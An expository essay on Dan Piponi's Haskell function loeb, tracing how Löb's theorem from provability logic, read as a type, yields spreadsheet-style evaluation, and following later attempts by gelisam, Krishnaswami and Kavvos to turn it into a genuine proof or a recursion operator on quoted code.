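# Piponi's loeb function: Löb's theorem read as spreadsheet evaluation

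## From Löb's theorem to the loeb function

The function `loeb` is a one-line program in Haskell, a functional programming language. Dan Piponi, who blogs as sigfpe, published it at Thanksgiving 2006 in a post titled *From Löb's Theorem to Spreadsheet Evaluation*. He started with Löb's theorem, a formula from mathematical logic, read it as the type of a program, and looked for a program that fitted. The one he found takes a row of cells, each holding a rule that may use the value of any other cell, and returns the row of values, roughly as a spreadsheet does when it recalculates.

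Löb's theorem is about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, and it has no obvious connection to spreadsheets. In the comments under Piponi's post, readers began debating how much the match between the theorem and the code matters, and later writers have continued the debate. Most of it depends on small differences between the logic and the code, so this section begins with the logic in some detail.

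### Provability and the box

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so that we can express claims about proofs as claims about numbers and reason about them inside PA. Logicians write □A, "box A", for the arithmetical sentence that means "A is provable in PA". The lecture notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* point out that □A contains A's code number, not the sentence A itself.

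Three facts about this box do nearly all the work.

- **Necessitation.** From a proof of A, one may infer □A. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and PA is strong enough to carry it out.
- **Axiom K**, □(A→B)→(□A→□B). Put a proof of A→B and a proof of A end to end, add B as the last line, and the result is a proof of B.
- **Axiom 4**, □A→□□A. This is the argument for necessitation carried out within PA itself. It takes, by the estimate in the same notes, "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering".

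Necessitation applies only to formulas proved from no assumptions. It is weaker than the formula A→□A, which means "if A is true, then A is provable". Gödel's first incompleteness theorem gives sentences that are true but unprovable, and A→□A is false for those. Much of the dispute over `loeb` depends on this distinction.

One might expect a further principle, □A→A: whatever is provable is true. Modal logicians call it axiom T. Every instance of it is true of PA, yet most instances are not provable in PA, and Löb's theorem marks out exactly which ones are. The question behind it came from the logician Leon Henkin, who asked in 1952 about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Is such a sentence provable? Martin Löb answered three years later that it is, and proved something more general:

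> If □A→A is provable in PA, then A is provable in PA.

So PA can vouch for its own proofs of A only in the trivial case where it already proves A. Löb also showed that this result is itself provable in PA, which gives the single formula that Piponi started from:

> □(□A→A)→□A

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is a contradiction. "If a contradiction is provable, then it holds" amounts to "PA is consistent", so a proof in PA of its own consistency would yield a proof of a contradiction.

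Provability logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb, is the modal logic formed by adding Löb's formula to classical logic, axiom K and the necessitation rule. Axiom 4 then follows, and adding T would make the system inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the theorems of GL are exactly the modal formulas that are provable in PA under every arithmetical interpretation. The same entry says that Löb's formula first appeared in modal form in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic.

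### Santa Claus, and why provability is safer than truth

Piponi introduces Löb's theorem with a paradox that Haskell Curry published in 1942. In Piponi's version, S is the sentence "If S is true, Santa Claus exists".

Suppose that S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists. Since we are supposing that S is true, Santa Claus exists. So we have proved, without assuming S, that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that conditional is S, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

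Any other claim would do in place of Santa Claus, so something must have gone wrong. In arithmetic the obstacle is easy to find. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic, so S has no translation there. A formula for the provable sentences does exist, however, because provability is only a matter of deriving strings of symbols from other strings by fixed rules. Replace "true" by "provable" and the sentence becomes legitimate. Gödel's diagonal lemma guarantees that for any A there is a sentence S for which PA proves the equivalence S ↔ (□S→A). The Santa Claus argument then runs as follows, on the assumption that □A→A is provable:

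1. S→(□S→A), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □S→□(□S→A), from 1 by necessitation and K.
3. □S→(□□S→□A), from 2 by K again.
4. □S→□□S, by axiom 4.
5. □S→□A, from 3 and 4.
6. □S→A, from 5 and the assumption □A→A.
7. S, from 6 and the other half of the equivalence.
8. □S, from 7 by necessitation.
9. A, from 6 and 8.

In the paradox, one can infer S from "S is true" and "S is true" from S. With provability, necessitation (line 8) still allows the step from a proof of S to □S, but nothing allows the step from □S to S. The proof uses K and axiom 4 to reach □A, then needs the premise □A→A (line 6) to reach A. The paradox needed no such premise. The argument therefore shows only that anyone who can prove "if there is a proof that Santa Claus exists, then he exists" can already prove that he exists. It doesn't prove that Santa Claus exists, because there is no reason to grant that anyone can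 prove that conditional.

Löb's 1955 paper credits a referee with noticing that its method of proof yields a new paradox in ordinary language. The referee was Henkin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017).

Piponi's diagnosis is the usual one, but at least one philosopher, Graham Priest (2021), has criticized it. Writing in *Inference*, Priest agrees that the two arguments share a structure, but notes that those who reject the paradox say some instances of "'A' is true if and only if A" fail, whereas every instance of □A→A is true, even if it can't be proved. Because axioms for arithmetic ought to capture its truths, Priest would prefer a system that proves all instances of □A→A, even if that means giving up modus ponens (the step from A and A→B to B). Löb's theorem fails in such a system, but `loeb` comes from the standard one, where the theorem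 holds.

### Reading the theorem as a type

The Curry–Howard correspondence connects logic to programming. A type describes what kind of value an expression has. `Int` is the type of whole numbers, and `a -> b` is the type of functions that take an `a` and return a `b`. Curry noticed in 1934 that function types look like logical implications, and William Howard worked the idea out in 1969. A proof of "A implies B" is a procedure for turning any proof of A into a proof of B, just as a function of type `a -> b` turns any value of type `a` into a value of type `b`. Types can therefore be read as propositions, and programs as proofs of them.

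The correspondence comes with two conditions that matter for `loeb`. First, the programs have to finish. Philip Wadler's *Propositions as Types* contrasts typed languages without general recursion, where every program halts, with languages that add it and so can compute more but can also run forever. Haskell has general recursion. Second, the correspondence originally arose for intuitionistic logic, in which a proof of "A or B" must show which of the two holds, while classical logic accepts "A or not A" for every A without showing which holds.

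Piponi used the correspondence as a recipe: "pick a theorem, find the corresponding type, and find a function of that type". A Haskell type often allows only one sensible function, so the last step can be nearly mechanical. Modal logic looked promising because axiom K has the same shape as the type of a standard Haskell function, `ap`. He found Löb's theorem in his copy of George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability*.

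That left the question of what □ should be in Haskell. Piponi put off deciding and assumed as little as he could: □ would be any functor. A functor is a type constructor `f`, something like "list of", together with an operation `fmap` that applies a function to everything inside. For lists, `fmap (+1) [1,2,3]` gives `[2,3,4]`. (Piponi took `fmap` to be the counterpart of K. It is in fact stronger, since it accepts a bare function where K has a boxed one, and Foner (2015), in *Getting a Quick Fix on Comonads*, is among those who object.) With that choice the translation is a matter of copying symbols:

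```
□ (□A  → A) → □A
f (f a -> a) -> f a
```

The target type signature in Haskell is `loeb :: Functor f => f (f a -> a) -> f a`, where `::` means "has type" and `Functor f =>` means "for any functor f".

### Finding the program

Suppose that `f` is a container such as a list. The argument of `loeb` is then a container of functions, and each of those functions expects a whole container of ordinary values, `f a`. The only thing of that type in sight is the result that `loeb` is supposed to return. So Piponi fed it back in:

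```haskell
loeb x = fmap (\a -> a (loeb x)) x
```

Here `x` is the container of functions. The anonymous function `\a -> a (loeb x)` takes a function `a` and applies it to `loeb x`, and `fmap` does this for every cell of `x`. Each cell has type `f a -> a` and `loeb x` has type `f a`, so each application returns an `a`, and the results together make an `f a`. The line is odd because `loeb x` appears on both sides of the equals sign, so each cell receives the finished container, including its own final value. Piponi writes that "the parts are all functions of the whole and loeb resolves the circularity", and adds that he had no idea what the line did when he wrote it.

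Most languages evaluate a function's argument before calling the function, so computing `loeb x` would require computing `loeb x` first, and so on without end. Haskell is lazy, meaning it evaluates an expression only when something needs its value, and only as far as needed. It can therefore build a list with a definite number of cells before computing their contents.

Piponi's first test depends on exactly this. The list is `[length, \x -> x!!0]`, where `x!!0` picks out element 0 of the list `x` (Haskell counts from zero). Call the result r. The definition gives

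r = [length of r, element 0 of r].

The length of r is 2, which one can see without knowing either value, since `fmap` never changes the number of cells. So element 0 is 2. Element 1 is a copy of element 0, so it is 2 as well, and the answer is `[2,2]`. The second cell refers to its neighbour much as a spreadsheet cell does, and this is what gave Piponi the idea for a larger test:

```haskell
[ (!!5), 3, (!!0)+(!!1), (!!2)*2, sum . take 3, 17 ]
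```

In spreadsheet terms, `(!!n)` means "the value in cell n", and `sum . take 3` means "add up the first three cells". The 2006 post leaves the answer for the reader to compute. *Relative Spreadsheets*, a 2007 blog post, gives it as `[17,3,20,40,40,17]`. The calculation by hand goes as follows.

| Cell | Rule | Cells it needs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `(!!5)` | 5 | 17 |
| 1 | `3` | none | 3 |
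| 2 | `(!!0)+(!!1)` | 0 and 1 | 17 + 3 = 20 |
| 3 | `(!!2)*2` | 2 | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| 4 | `sum . take 3` | 0, 1 and 2 | 17 + 3 + 20 = 40 |
| 5 | `17` | none | 17 |

Cell 0 refers to a cell at the end of the row and cell 3 refers to an earlier one, but the programmer doesn't have to specify the order in which to evaluate them. Evaluating cell 3 requires cell 2, which requires cells 0 and 1, and cell 0 requires cell 5, which holds a constant. Once Haskell has that constant, it can compute cell 0 and then the cells that depend on it. If the references were circular, evaluation would never finish. Even without circular references, this version of `loeb` may compute the same cell many times.

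A careful reader may have noticed that the list should not be legal. All elements of a Haskell list must have the same type, and this one seems to mix functions with the plain numbers 3 and 17. One commenter raised the point, loaded the code, and withdrew the objection. ("Num's sneaky!" Piponi replied.) `Num` is Haskell's class of number-like types, the ones that support addition, multiplication and so on, and the language lets programmers add new members to it. Piponi had found a definition on the web, whose author he could no longer trace, that adds functions. One line of it does the trick:

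```haskell
fromInteger = const . fromInteger
```

A numeral in a Haskell program is shorthand for `fromInteger` applied to an integer, which, as *A Gentle Introduction to Haskell, Version 98* explains, lets programmers use ordinary numerals with their own numeric types. For functions, `fromInteger` now turns 3 into `const 3`, the function that ignores its input and returns 3. The rest of the definition adds or multiplies functions by adding or multiplying their results, so `(!!0)+(!!1)` takes a sheet and adds its first two cells. In Piponi's example, f(x) = x² and g(x) = 2x + 1, so `(f+g) 3` is 9 + 7 = 16. The definition is a convenience, and `loeb` does not depend on it. *Going back to the future with fix points*, a short retelling of the post, writes out `const 3` and `const 17`, spells out the sums as functions, and gets the same six numbers.

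Whether a spreadsheet really works this way depends on how one looks at it. In a January 2007 mailing-list exchange about Excel, Lennart Augustsson offered the natural alternative, that a sheet is a set of definitions such as x = 5, y = x + 2 and z = x × y, and that nobody would call y and z functions. Piponi (2007), in *Is Excel the most used -- and fucntional -- programming lanuage on Earth?*, replied that they agreed about functions but differed about spreadsheets, since he saw a spreadsheet as one where "every cell is a function of the entire spreadsheet". Both pictures give the same values, but Piponi's is the one that fits the type, where `f a -> a` is the type of a cell's rule and `f a` is the type of the sheet the rule refers to.

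### Factorials

Lists are only one functor. Functions from a fixed input type form another: a function on the whole numbers is like a container with one cell for every number. In a postscript Piponi uses this to compute factorials. He writes the program in Haskell's notation for monads, a way of chaining steps together; with plain functions instead, it comes to this:

```haskell
fact = loeb rules
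rules 0 = \sheet -> 1
rules n = \sheet -> n * sheet (n - 1)
```

Here `rules` holds one rule for each n. The rule in cell 0 returns 1 whatever the rest of the sheet contains. The rule in any other cell n takes the finished sheet as `sheet` and multiplies n by the value in cell n − 1. So `fact 3` is 3 × `fact 2`, which is 3 × 2 × `fact 1`, which is 3 × 2 × 1 × `fact 0`, or 6. No rule calls itself, so all of the recursion comes from `loeb`.

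Piponi calls `loeb` "a curious monadic variant of the Y combinator". The Y combinator, called `fix` in Haskell, has type `(a -> a) -> a`. It takes a function g and returns a value x with x = g x, and is the standard way to get unrestricted recursion from a single function. In the simplest case, where the container is just the value itself, `loeb` has this same type. When Augustsson commented under the post that the code looked dangerously like a circular proof, Piponi agreed that it was "about as circular as you can get", because in that simplest case `loeb` is the Y combinator.

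### What Piponi claimed for it

Right after the spreadsheet example, Piponi cautions that he sees no deep connection between Löb's theorem and spreadsheet evaluation, only "a vague conceptual similarity", in that both involve "borrowing against the future". The premise □A→A lets someone arguing for A rely on the provability of A before it is established, much as a cell's rule relies on a sheet that is not yet complete. But Löb's theorem guarantees that A is provable if □A→A is, whereas `loeb` does not guarantee every cell a value, since a cell whose rule is "my own value" never gets one.

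His other reason was that provability logic is classical, while the Curry–Howard correspondence in its original form is intuitionistic. This is probably the weaker reason on its own, since Wadler lists classical logic among the systems the correspondence has since been extended to, and the nine-line proof above uses only implication and the box, not "A or not A". The warning was still fair, because proofs in the logic Boolos's book covers are not in general programs, and a program whose type matches one of that logic's formulas need not have anything to do with provability.

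Piponi did value having been "led directly to this function by some abstract nonsense", and this part of his view is hard to fault. He told Augustsson that he had used the type only as inspiration. A theorem can help someone find a program without being about that program, as long as it supplies a well-formed type that nobody would think of unprompted. Löb's formula did well by that standard. Piponi said he had searched the web hard for another function of the same type and found none, until a reader, Nick Frisby, pointed him to a close relative called `cfix`, by David Menendez.

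When a commenter doubted that functors behave like modal boxes, though, Piponi replied that he was unsure of a deep connection, adding in brackets that "there is surely some link." In *Comonads and reading from the future* (February 2007), he described `loeb` and `cfix` as functions that "read data from the future", meaning output the program has not computed yet. When Frisby observed that the two functions differ as absolute cell references differ from relative ones, Piponi found it "truly bizarre" that "fiddling about semi-randomly with types" had led him back to something every Excel user knows.

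## The objection that loeb does not prove Löb's theorem

The type of `loeb` corresponds to Löb's theorem, but Piponi's readers found two faults with treating its one-line definition as a proof: `fmap` assumes more than provability logic allows, and the definition is circular. The first fault is easy to fix. The second is much harder, and the people who worked on it in 2014 ended up with a long program that behaves much like Piponi's short one.

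### fmap is stronger than axiom K

Ashley Yakeley, commenting under *From Löb's Theorem to Spreadsheet Evaluation*, objected that Piponi had mixed up two operations. As formulas, they differ by one box:

```
fmap:    (A→B) → □A → □B
K:      □(A→B) → □A → □B
```

K needs A→B to be provable, whereas `fmap` needs it only to be true. To see how much that matters, put a trivially true formula for A, such as 0 = 0. The formula for `fmap` becomes

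(0=0 → B) → □(0=0) → □B.

Here "0=0 → B" is equivalent to B, and □(0=0) holds by necessitation. This leaves B→□B, or "whatever is true is provable", which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

The same derivation works in Haskell. Let `u` be any value of type `f ()`, where `()` is a type with a single, uninformative value. Then

```haskell
box b = fmap (const b) u
```

has type `a -> f a`. It overwrites whatever is in `u` with `b`, so if `u` is the one-element list `[()]`, then `box 5` is `[5]`.

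Adding B→□B to provability logic would make □A hold for every A, so the box would be useless. If B is "PA is consistent", the new principle becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA proves that it is consistent". But PA can prove Gödel's second theorem, which says that if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. Together these imply that if PA is consistent, it is inconsistent. PA would therefore be inconsistent and prove everything.

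Yakeley wrote that `fmap` is "definitely not provable in any modal logic". That claim is too strong for boxes in general. As nLab's *Löb's theorem* notes, the "later" modality ▷, a box for things that become available one step later, typically satisfies P→▷P. Yakeley was right about provability, though, and Piponi didn't dispute it. He answered that he had spent a good deal of time on modal axioms and that "things have a habit of not quite working out the way you want." He had chosen a functor to assume as little as possible, but even that assumes more than provability logic allows.

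Nick Frisby offered a partial defence in the same comments. Values in Haskell never change, so perhaps we should read every plain Haskell type as already having a box in front of it. The first argument of `fmap` would then be □(A→B). Frisby made the point for monads, which he matched with the modal operator for "possibly", but it carries over to the box. The defence works for a function written out in full, since a complete program is like a formula proved from no assumptions, and necessitation applies to it. It doesn't work for a function that depends on an unknown input, such as `const b`. Piponi's definition applies `fmap` to a function of this second kind, `\a -> a (loeb x)`, which depends on the input `x`.

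There is a way round this. The function uses `x` only through `loeb x`, which has a boxed type, and axiom 4 can add another box to that. Write `mp` for K and `dup` for axiom 4. Then

```haskell
loeb x = mp x (dup (loeb x))
```

has the right type and doesn't use `fmap` at all. So the first objection, which is also behind Foner's later remark that `loeb` "cheats", is an objection to Piponi's choice of assumptions, and one can choose better ones. But `loeb x` still appears on both sides of the equals sign.

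### A proof of everything

Augustsson was right to suspect a circular proof, because the usual proof of the theorem never uses its own conclusion. Piponi replied that for the identity functor `loeb` is just the Y combinator, which is a bigger concession than it may seem.

The identity functor is the "container" that consists of the value alone, so □A is A and Löb's formula becomes (A→A)→A. Since every formula implies itself, this would prove every formula, true or false. In a programming language, a false proposition corresponds to a type with no values. If a function had type `(a -> a) -> a` for every `a`, applying it to the identity function on the empty type would have to return a value of that type, and none exists. A total language, where every call returns, therefore cannot contain such a function, but Haskell can because it allows calls that never return.

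Haskell's type checker accepts even `loeb = loeb` at Piponi's type. So when a definition type-checks in Haskell, we can't conclude from that alone that the corresponding formula is a theorem.

### The attempt to write a real proof

In September 2014, a member of the forum LessWrong asked in an open thread how to write `loeb` properly. The member wanted a program that followed the textbook proof and could be translated into a total language, and proposed building it from just two operations, `mp` (K) and `dup` (axiom 4).

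The first solution offered also assumed a function of type `a -> p a`. The questioner rejected this as too strong, then noticed a more general problem. If the identity functor satisfies all of the assumptions, a total program built from them would give a total Y combinator, which cannot exist. So a genuine proof needs at least one assumption that the identity functor does not satisfy.

The questioner's own two operations also fail this test. When □A is just A, K becomes (A→B)→A→B and axiom 4 becomes A→A, both trivial. Necessitation holds trivially too.

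Logicians know this argument in another form. In the possible-worlds models that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. Löb's formula is valid in just those frames where accessibility is transitive and no infinite chain leads from world to accessible world. Now take a single world that has access only to itself. It breaks the second condition, since one can go from it to itself forever. In that world □A is the same as A, K and axiom 4 hold, and Löb's formula fails for any false A. This is the identity functor again. The missing ingredient is the diagonal lemma, which supplies the self-referential sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem. The 2014 programs call this sentence Ψ:

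Ψ ↔ (□Ψ→A).

After getting help from Haskell programmers on Reddit, the questioner posted a full version on LessWrong on 19 September and commented under Piponi's post that Yakeley's objections had prompted it. The main idea is to use two type constructors where Piponi uses one. `Theorem a` stands for ⊢A, meaning that A can be derived from no assumptions. `Provable a` stands for the formula □A. A theorem about provability, such as ⊢□A→□□A, needs both.

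The reason for separating them is necessitation, the rule that infers ⊢□A from ⊢A. The Reddit programmers at first wrote this rule as a function from `a` to `Provable a`. One of them, Samuel Gélineau (gelisam), later published his own version of the proof, *Encoding provability logic and Löb's theorem in Haskell*, in which he calls this encoding a "common mistake". One can call a function anywhere, including on the input of another function, and under Curry–Howard an input is an assumption. So one can assume A, box it to get □A, and then discharge the assumption to get A→□A, the same false principle that `fmap` led to. With the rule in its proper form, one has to discharge the assumption before boxing. This gives ⊢A→A and then ⊢□(A→A), which is harmless.

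In the two-constructor version, necessitation has the type `Theorem a -> Theorem (Provable a)`. You can't apply it to an input of type `a`, because an `a` is not a `Theorem a`. Applying necessitation to something merely assumed is an easy mistake to make on paper too. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008), a proof in pictures that the LessWrong post mentions, ends with a puzzle that "proves" 2 = 1 by misusing the theorem in a way that depends on applying necessitation to a formula under an assumption.

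The post assumes eight things: three rules of ordinary logic; necessitation, K and axiom 4; and the two directions of the equivalence for Ψ. Each has the value `undefined`, a Haskell placeholder that fits any type and crashes the program if anything evaluates it. So the program type-checks but does not compute anything. Type-checking in Haskell proves little, since `loeb = loeb` also type-checks. But a reader can see that each step uses only earlier steps, so the program is a real derivation of Löb's theorem from the eight assumptions. Piponi's line fails that check because it uses `loeb` in its own definition.

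The assumption about Ψ is by far the largest, and one reader suggested it might be the core of the theorem. The reply described three approaches. The least ambitious is to assume only the fixed point that the proof uses, as the post does. The next is to assume fixed points for all formulas with one variable, which is awkward in Haskell because the language has no functions written directly at the level of types. The most ambitious is to prove the diagonal lemma itself, with a full account of how formulas get their code numbers.

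### Running the proof

The version by gelisam has the same steps but takes the assumptions as inputs, so anyone who can supply them can run the proof. The numbering follows Wikipedia's proof and starts at 3. Every line below is a theorem, with ⊢ in front of it.

| Step | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ψ→(□Ψ→A) | one direction of the equivalence for Ψ |
| 4 | □(Ψ→(□Ψ→A)) | necessitation on 3 |
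| 5 | □Ψ→□(□Ψ→A) | K and 4 |
| 6 | □(□Ψ→A)→(□□Ψ→□A) | K |
| 7 | □Ψ→(□□Ψ→□A) | 5 followed by 6 |
| 8 | □Ψ→□□Ψ | axiom 4 |
| 9 | □Ψ→□A | 7 and 8 |
| 10 | □Ψ→A | 9 followed by the premise □A→A |
| 11 | (□Ψ→A)→Ψ | the other direction of the equivalence |
| 12 | Ψ | 11 and 10 |
| 13 | □Ψ | necessitation on 12 |
| 14 | A | 10 and 13 |

This is the proof from the Santa Claus argument with the intermediate lines filled in and a different name for the self-referential sentence. Each line is one short definition in the code. For instance, step 10 is `logic2 step9 premise`, where `logic2` derives A→C from A→B and B→C.

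Running the proof requires definitions of ⊢ and □. In gelisam's example, both are the same type, `Pair`, which holds a value and a non-empty text log. Each rule adds its name to the log. Many common Haskell functors would have satisfied the rules more easily, but they come with a function of type `a -> f a`, and the example was meant to show that the proof works without one. Because the log can't be empty, there is no neutral text to attach to a fresh value.

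This only partly succeeds. The program has a helper called `writing` that attaches any given text to any given value, so `writing "x"` is a function from `a` to boxed `a`. `Pair` only lacks a function of that type that adds nothing to the log. The derivation is unaffected because it never relies on `writing` as a general principle, but the example does not show a setting where truth and provability differ.

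Using one type for both ⊢ and □ also produces the type that Piponi started from. The program's premise has type `t (p a -> a)` and its result has type `t a`, where `t` is ⊢ and `p` is □. If `t` and `p` are both `f`, the function from premise to result has type `f (f a -> a) -> f a`.

The remaining input is the premise, □A→A. Since a `Pair` contains a value, the obvious choice is a function that returns that value, but the program then loops forever. gelisam remarks that this is not surprising in hindsight, because the result could then have any type, including `Void`, Haskell's empty type. In logical terms, a function that unwraps every box amounts to axiom T for every A, and by Löb's theorem, a system that proves every instance of T proves everything.

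The second premise comes from Piponi's first test:

```haskell
premise (Pair _ xs) = [length xs, xs !! 0]
```

It ignores the log. This time the program stops and returns `[2,2]`, as in Piponi's post, along with a log of fourteen entries. A run of six (Rule3, Psi1, Rule1, Rule3, Rule2, Premise) occurs twice because the proof uses step 10 twice, once to reach Ψ and once to reach A.

The matching answers are less significant than they seem, because the two programs put the spreadsheet in different places. Piponi's program uses the list itself as the box, while this one uses the logged pair as the box and keeps the list inside it as an ordinary value. Both return `[2,2]` because both compute a list `xs` that equals `[length xs, xs !! 0]`, and plain `fix` would compute the same list without any boxes.

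### How Ψ brings the circularity back

No step from 3 to 14 refers to itself or to a later step, and yet the program can loop. The recursion comes from Ψ. The LessWrong post could leave Ψ undefined because nobody was going to run it, but gelisam needed an actual type, and used one that a Reddit user had suggested. Slightly simplified, it is

```haskell
data Psi p a = MkPsi (p (Psi p a) -> a)
```

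A value of type `Psi p a` wraps a function from a boxed `Psi p a` to `a`. Wrapping and unwrapping this function give the two directions of Ψ ↔ (□Ψ→A).

What such a type makes possible is easiest to see without the box:

```haskell
data Psi a = Wrap (Psi a -> a)
unwrap (Wrap f) = f

y g = step10 (Wrap step10)
  where step10 x = g (unwrap x x)
```

The parts of the program match the steps of the proof. `step10` goes from Ψ to A, `Wrap step10` is the Ψ of step 12, and applying one to the other is step 14. When evaluated, `y g` becomes `step10 (Wrap step10)`, which unwraps to `g (step10 (Wrap step10))`, or `g (y g)`. So `y` is the Y combinator, although no function in the program calls itself, because the circularity is now in the type. Without its box, Ψ is also Curry's paradoxical sentence, "if this sentence is true, then A", so we should expect it to prove anything.

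Agda, a language for writing proofs as well as programs, requires programs to terminate, and its positivity checker rejects types like `Psi`. Roughly, the checker forbids a type from occurring to the left of an arrow in the arguments of its own constructors. Agda's manual page *Positivity Checking* includes a similar type, whose constructor takes a function from `D` to `D`, and which can be declared only with the check switched off. The restriction is needed because types of this kind let one prove absurdity or write programs that never terminate, which *Positive but not strictly positive types* (Sicard-Ramírez, 2015) mentions as a known fact.

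Provability logic does allow a less troublesome Ψ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that self-referential definitions like this one, where the sentence refers to itself only inside a box, always have a solution that doesn't mention itself. Here the solution is □A→A. But checking that it works requires deriving □A from □(□A→A), which is Löb's theorem, so a program that used this Ψ would need `loeb` as one of its inputs.

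At the end of the code, gelisam hopes that other choices of types might give something more useful, but until then would "stick with Dan's version", because it has far fewer premises and "does basically the same thing". This seems right as advice to a programmer, since anyone who wants to evaluate a list of cells gains nothing from twelve lines of modal logic and a type that brings in the Y combinator.

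That verdict is too harsh on the proof. Piponi's function accepts every functor, including the identity functor, so no total language can define it. The longer program accepts only a box that comes with a suitable Ψ, and in a total language the identity functor has none. These extra premises make the longer program a proof, and a different Ψ could satisfy them without circularity. In arithmetic, □Ψ contains the code number of Ψ, whereas a `Pair` that holds a `Psi` contains the runnable `Psi` itself.

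## The view that Löb's theorem is recursion on quoted programs

Suppose the box holds code in programming, as it does in arithmetic, so that □A is the type of source code for programs of type A. Axiom K then combines code for a function and code for an argument into code for the function applied to the argument. Axiom 4 adds another layer of quotation. On this reading, the standard proof of Löb's theorem is almost exactly the standard definition of the Y combinator, so the theorem resembles a recursion operator in much more than its type.

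### The proof with its boxes erased

Neel Krishnaswami, a computer scientist, gave the most explicit version on his blog in 2016, after reading Foner's paper. A comment under *Löb's Lemma*, a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, credits him with the construction. Krishnaswami took the same Wikipedia proof that gelisam followed and wrote it as a single expression in a small typed language. Here is the Y combinator, followed by his proof (`λs. e` is the function that takes s and returns e):

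```
y : (A → A) → A
y f =
  let h = f in
  let g = λs. let t = s in h (unfold t t) in
  g (fold g)

lob : □(□A → A) → □A
lob f =
  let box h = f in
  let box g = box (λs. let box t = s in
                       h (box (unfold t (box t)))) in
  box (g (box (fold g)))
```

In the second program, `box e` is the quoted code of e, and `let box x = e` opens a piece of quoted code and names its contents x. `fold` and `unfold` do the job that `Wrap` and `unwrap` did earlier. (Krishnaswami's last line has `g (fold g)`, which must be a slip, because g expects a boxed argument. The code above restores the missing box and uses different variable names.)

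The two programs match line by line. The first line of each takes the input f, and `lob` also opens its box. The second line builds a function g that applies its argument to itself, except that `lob` applies it to a quotation of itself. The third line applies g to g, again with quotation in `lob`. If you delete every `box` from `lob`, you get exactly `y`.

Now run the code that `lob` returns. Call its contents p, so that p is `g (box (fold g))`. One round of evaluation turns p into `h` applied to a box, and the code in that box is p again, apart from an `unfold` and a `fold` that cancel. So the two programs solve slightly different equations:

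- `y` finds an x with x = f x.
- `lob` finds a p with p = h ⌜p⌝, where h is the function inside the box f and ⌜p⌝ is the code of p.

The types of g differ in the same way. For `y` to type-check, we need a type M equivalent to M→A, the kind of type that Agda rejects. Krishnaswami uses a *modal* recursive type, in which every self-reference automatically gets a box. M is then equivalent to □M→A, which is the sentence Ψ from the proof of Löb's theorem.

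Adding the box to the type does not by itself prevent looping. Gelisam's type for Ψ had a box in the same place, but the program could still loop because anyone can take the value out of a `Pair`. Krishnaswami's language forbids this extraction. It separates code variables, which come from opening a box, from ordinary variables, which stand for values. A quotation may use only code variables, because source code can't in general be recovered from a value. This rules out A→□A. A code variable may appear only inside another quotation, so one can open a box to build a new box but not to run its contents. This rules out □A→A, axiom T.

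Krishnaswami warned in a postscript that he had not proved anything about the system, though he expected the proofs to be straightforward. When a reader asked for a simple way to see that the modal recursive types are consistent, another reader guessed at a method. De Jongh and Sambin's theorem gives part of the answer. Each modal recursive type corresponds to a formula of GL that does not mention itself, and if we substitute those formulas, every rule of the language becomes a valid step in GL. So some types have no programs, as consistency requires. This argument does not show whether every program in the language halts.

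### Programs that receive their own source code

Kavvos proved results about a language of this kind in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom* (2017). He called it Intensional PCF, after PCF, a small typed language with ordinary recursion that theorists have studied since the 1970s. An operation is "intensional" in his sense if it can distinguish two programs that compute the same thing, for example by counting the symbols in each.

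Kavvos did not use a recursive type. He built the recursion in, with one new rule:

> If M has type A, where M may use a variable z of type □A, then `fix z in box M` has type □A.

Apart from z, M may use only code variables. The expression evaluates in one step:

```
fix z in box M   →   box (M, with "fix z in box M" in place of z)
```

Within M, z stands for the code of the whole program. To derive Löb's formula, we take a boxed function f of type □A→A, open the box, and form `fix z in box (f z)`.

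Recursion on quoted programs gives a function access to its own source code, whereas ordinary recursion only lets it call itself and use the results. The first recursion theorem describes ordinary recursion, and guarantees that for every f there is a u with u = f u. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, guarantees a u with u = f ⌜u⌝, where ⌜u⌝ is the source code of u. So f can measure, edit or print that code as well as run it.

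With an interpreter, which turns ⌜u⌝ back into u, the second theorem implies the first. To show this, you apply the second theorem to a function that interprets its input and then applies f to the result. Kavvos thinks it far from evident that the first implies the second.

Adding types connects this to Löb. If u has type A, then ⌜u⌝ has type □A, so f must have type □A→A. Kleene's theorem therefore takes any f of type □A→A and returns something of type A. This is Löb's rule, the version of the theorem that infers A from □A→A. In Kavvos's words, "the type of the Second Recursion Theorem is the Gödel-Löb axiom". He credits his supervisor, Samson Abramsky, with observing that erasing the box from Löb's formula gives the type of Y. Krishnaswami's pair of programs shows that the box can be erased from the proof as well.

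One of the paper's examples is a computer virus, following a model by Leonard Adleman. Suppose `infect` takes viral code and a file, and returns either the file or an infected version of it. Then `fix z in box (infect z)` is a virus. When it runs, it becomes `infect` applied to the virus's own code, which can then copy that code into the next file. Ordinary recursion would not be enough, because a virus needs its own text in order to copy it.

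The other example is "parallel or", a function that takes two true-or-false computations and returns true if either one does, even if the other never finishes. Gordon Plotkin proved that no PCF program can do this, since a program has to pick one computation to wait for and may wait forever. A program that has the code of both computations can alternate between them, one step at a time, and stop when either returns true.

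### What Kavvos proved, and what he gave up

Letting programs inspect code can easily make a language inconsistent. Kavvos found this problem in an earlier proposal by Murdoch Gabbay and Aleksandar Nanevski, which included a test, `is-app`, for whether a piece of code consists of one expression applied to another. A program can bind the contents of some code to a variable u and then run the test on u. It returns true if we substitute the actual code, say P applied to Q, before running the test, but false if we run the test first, because the variable u is not an application.

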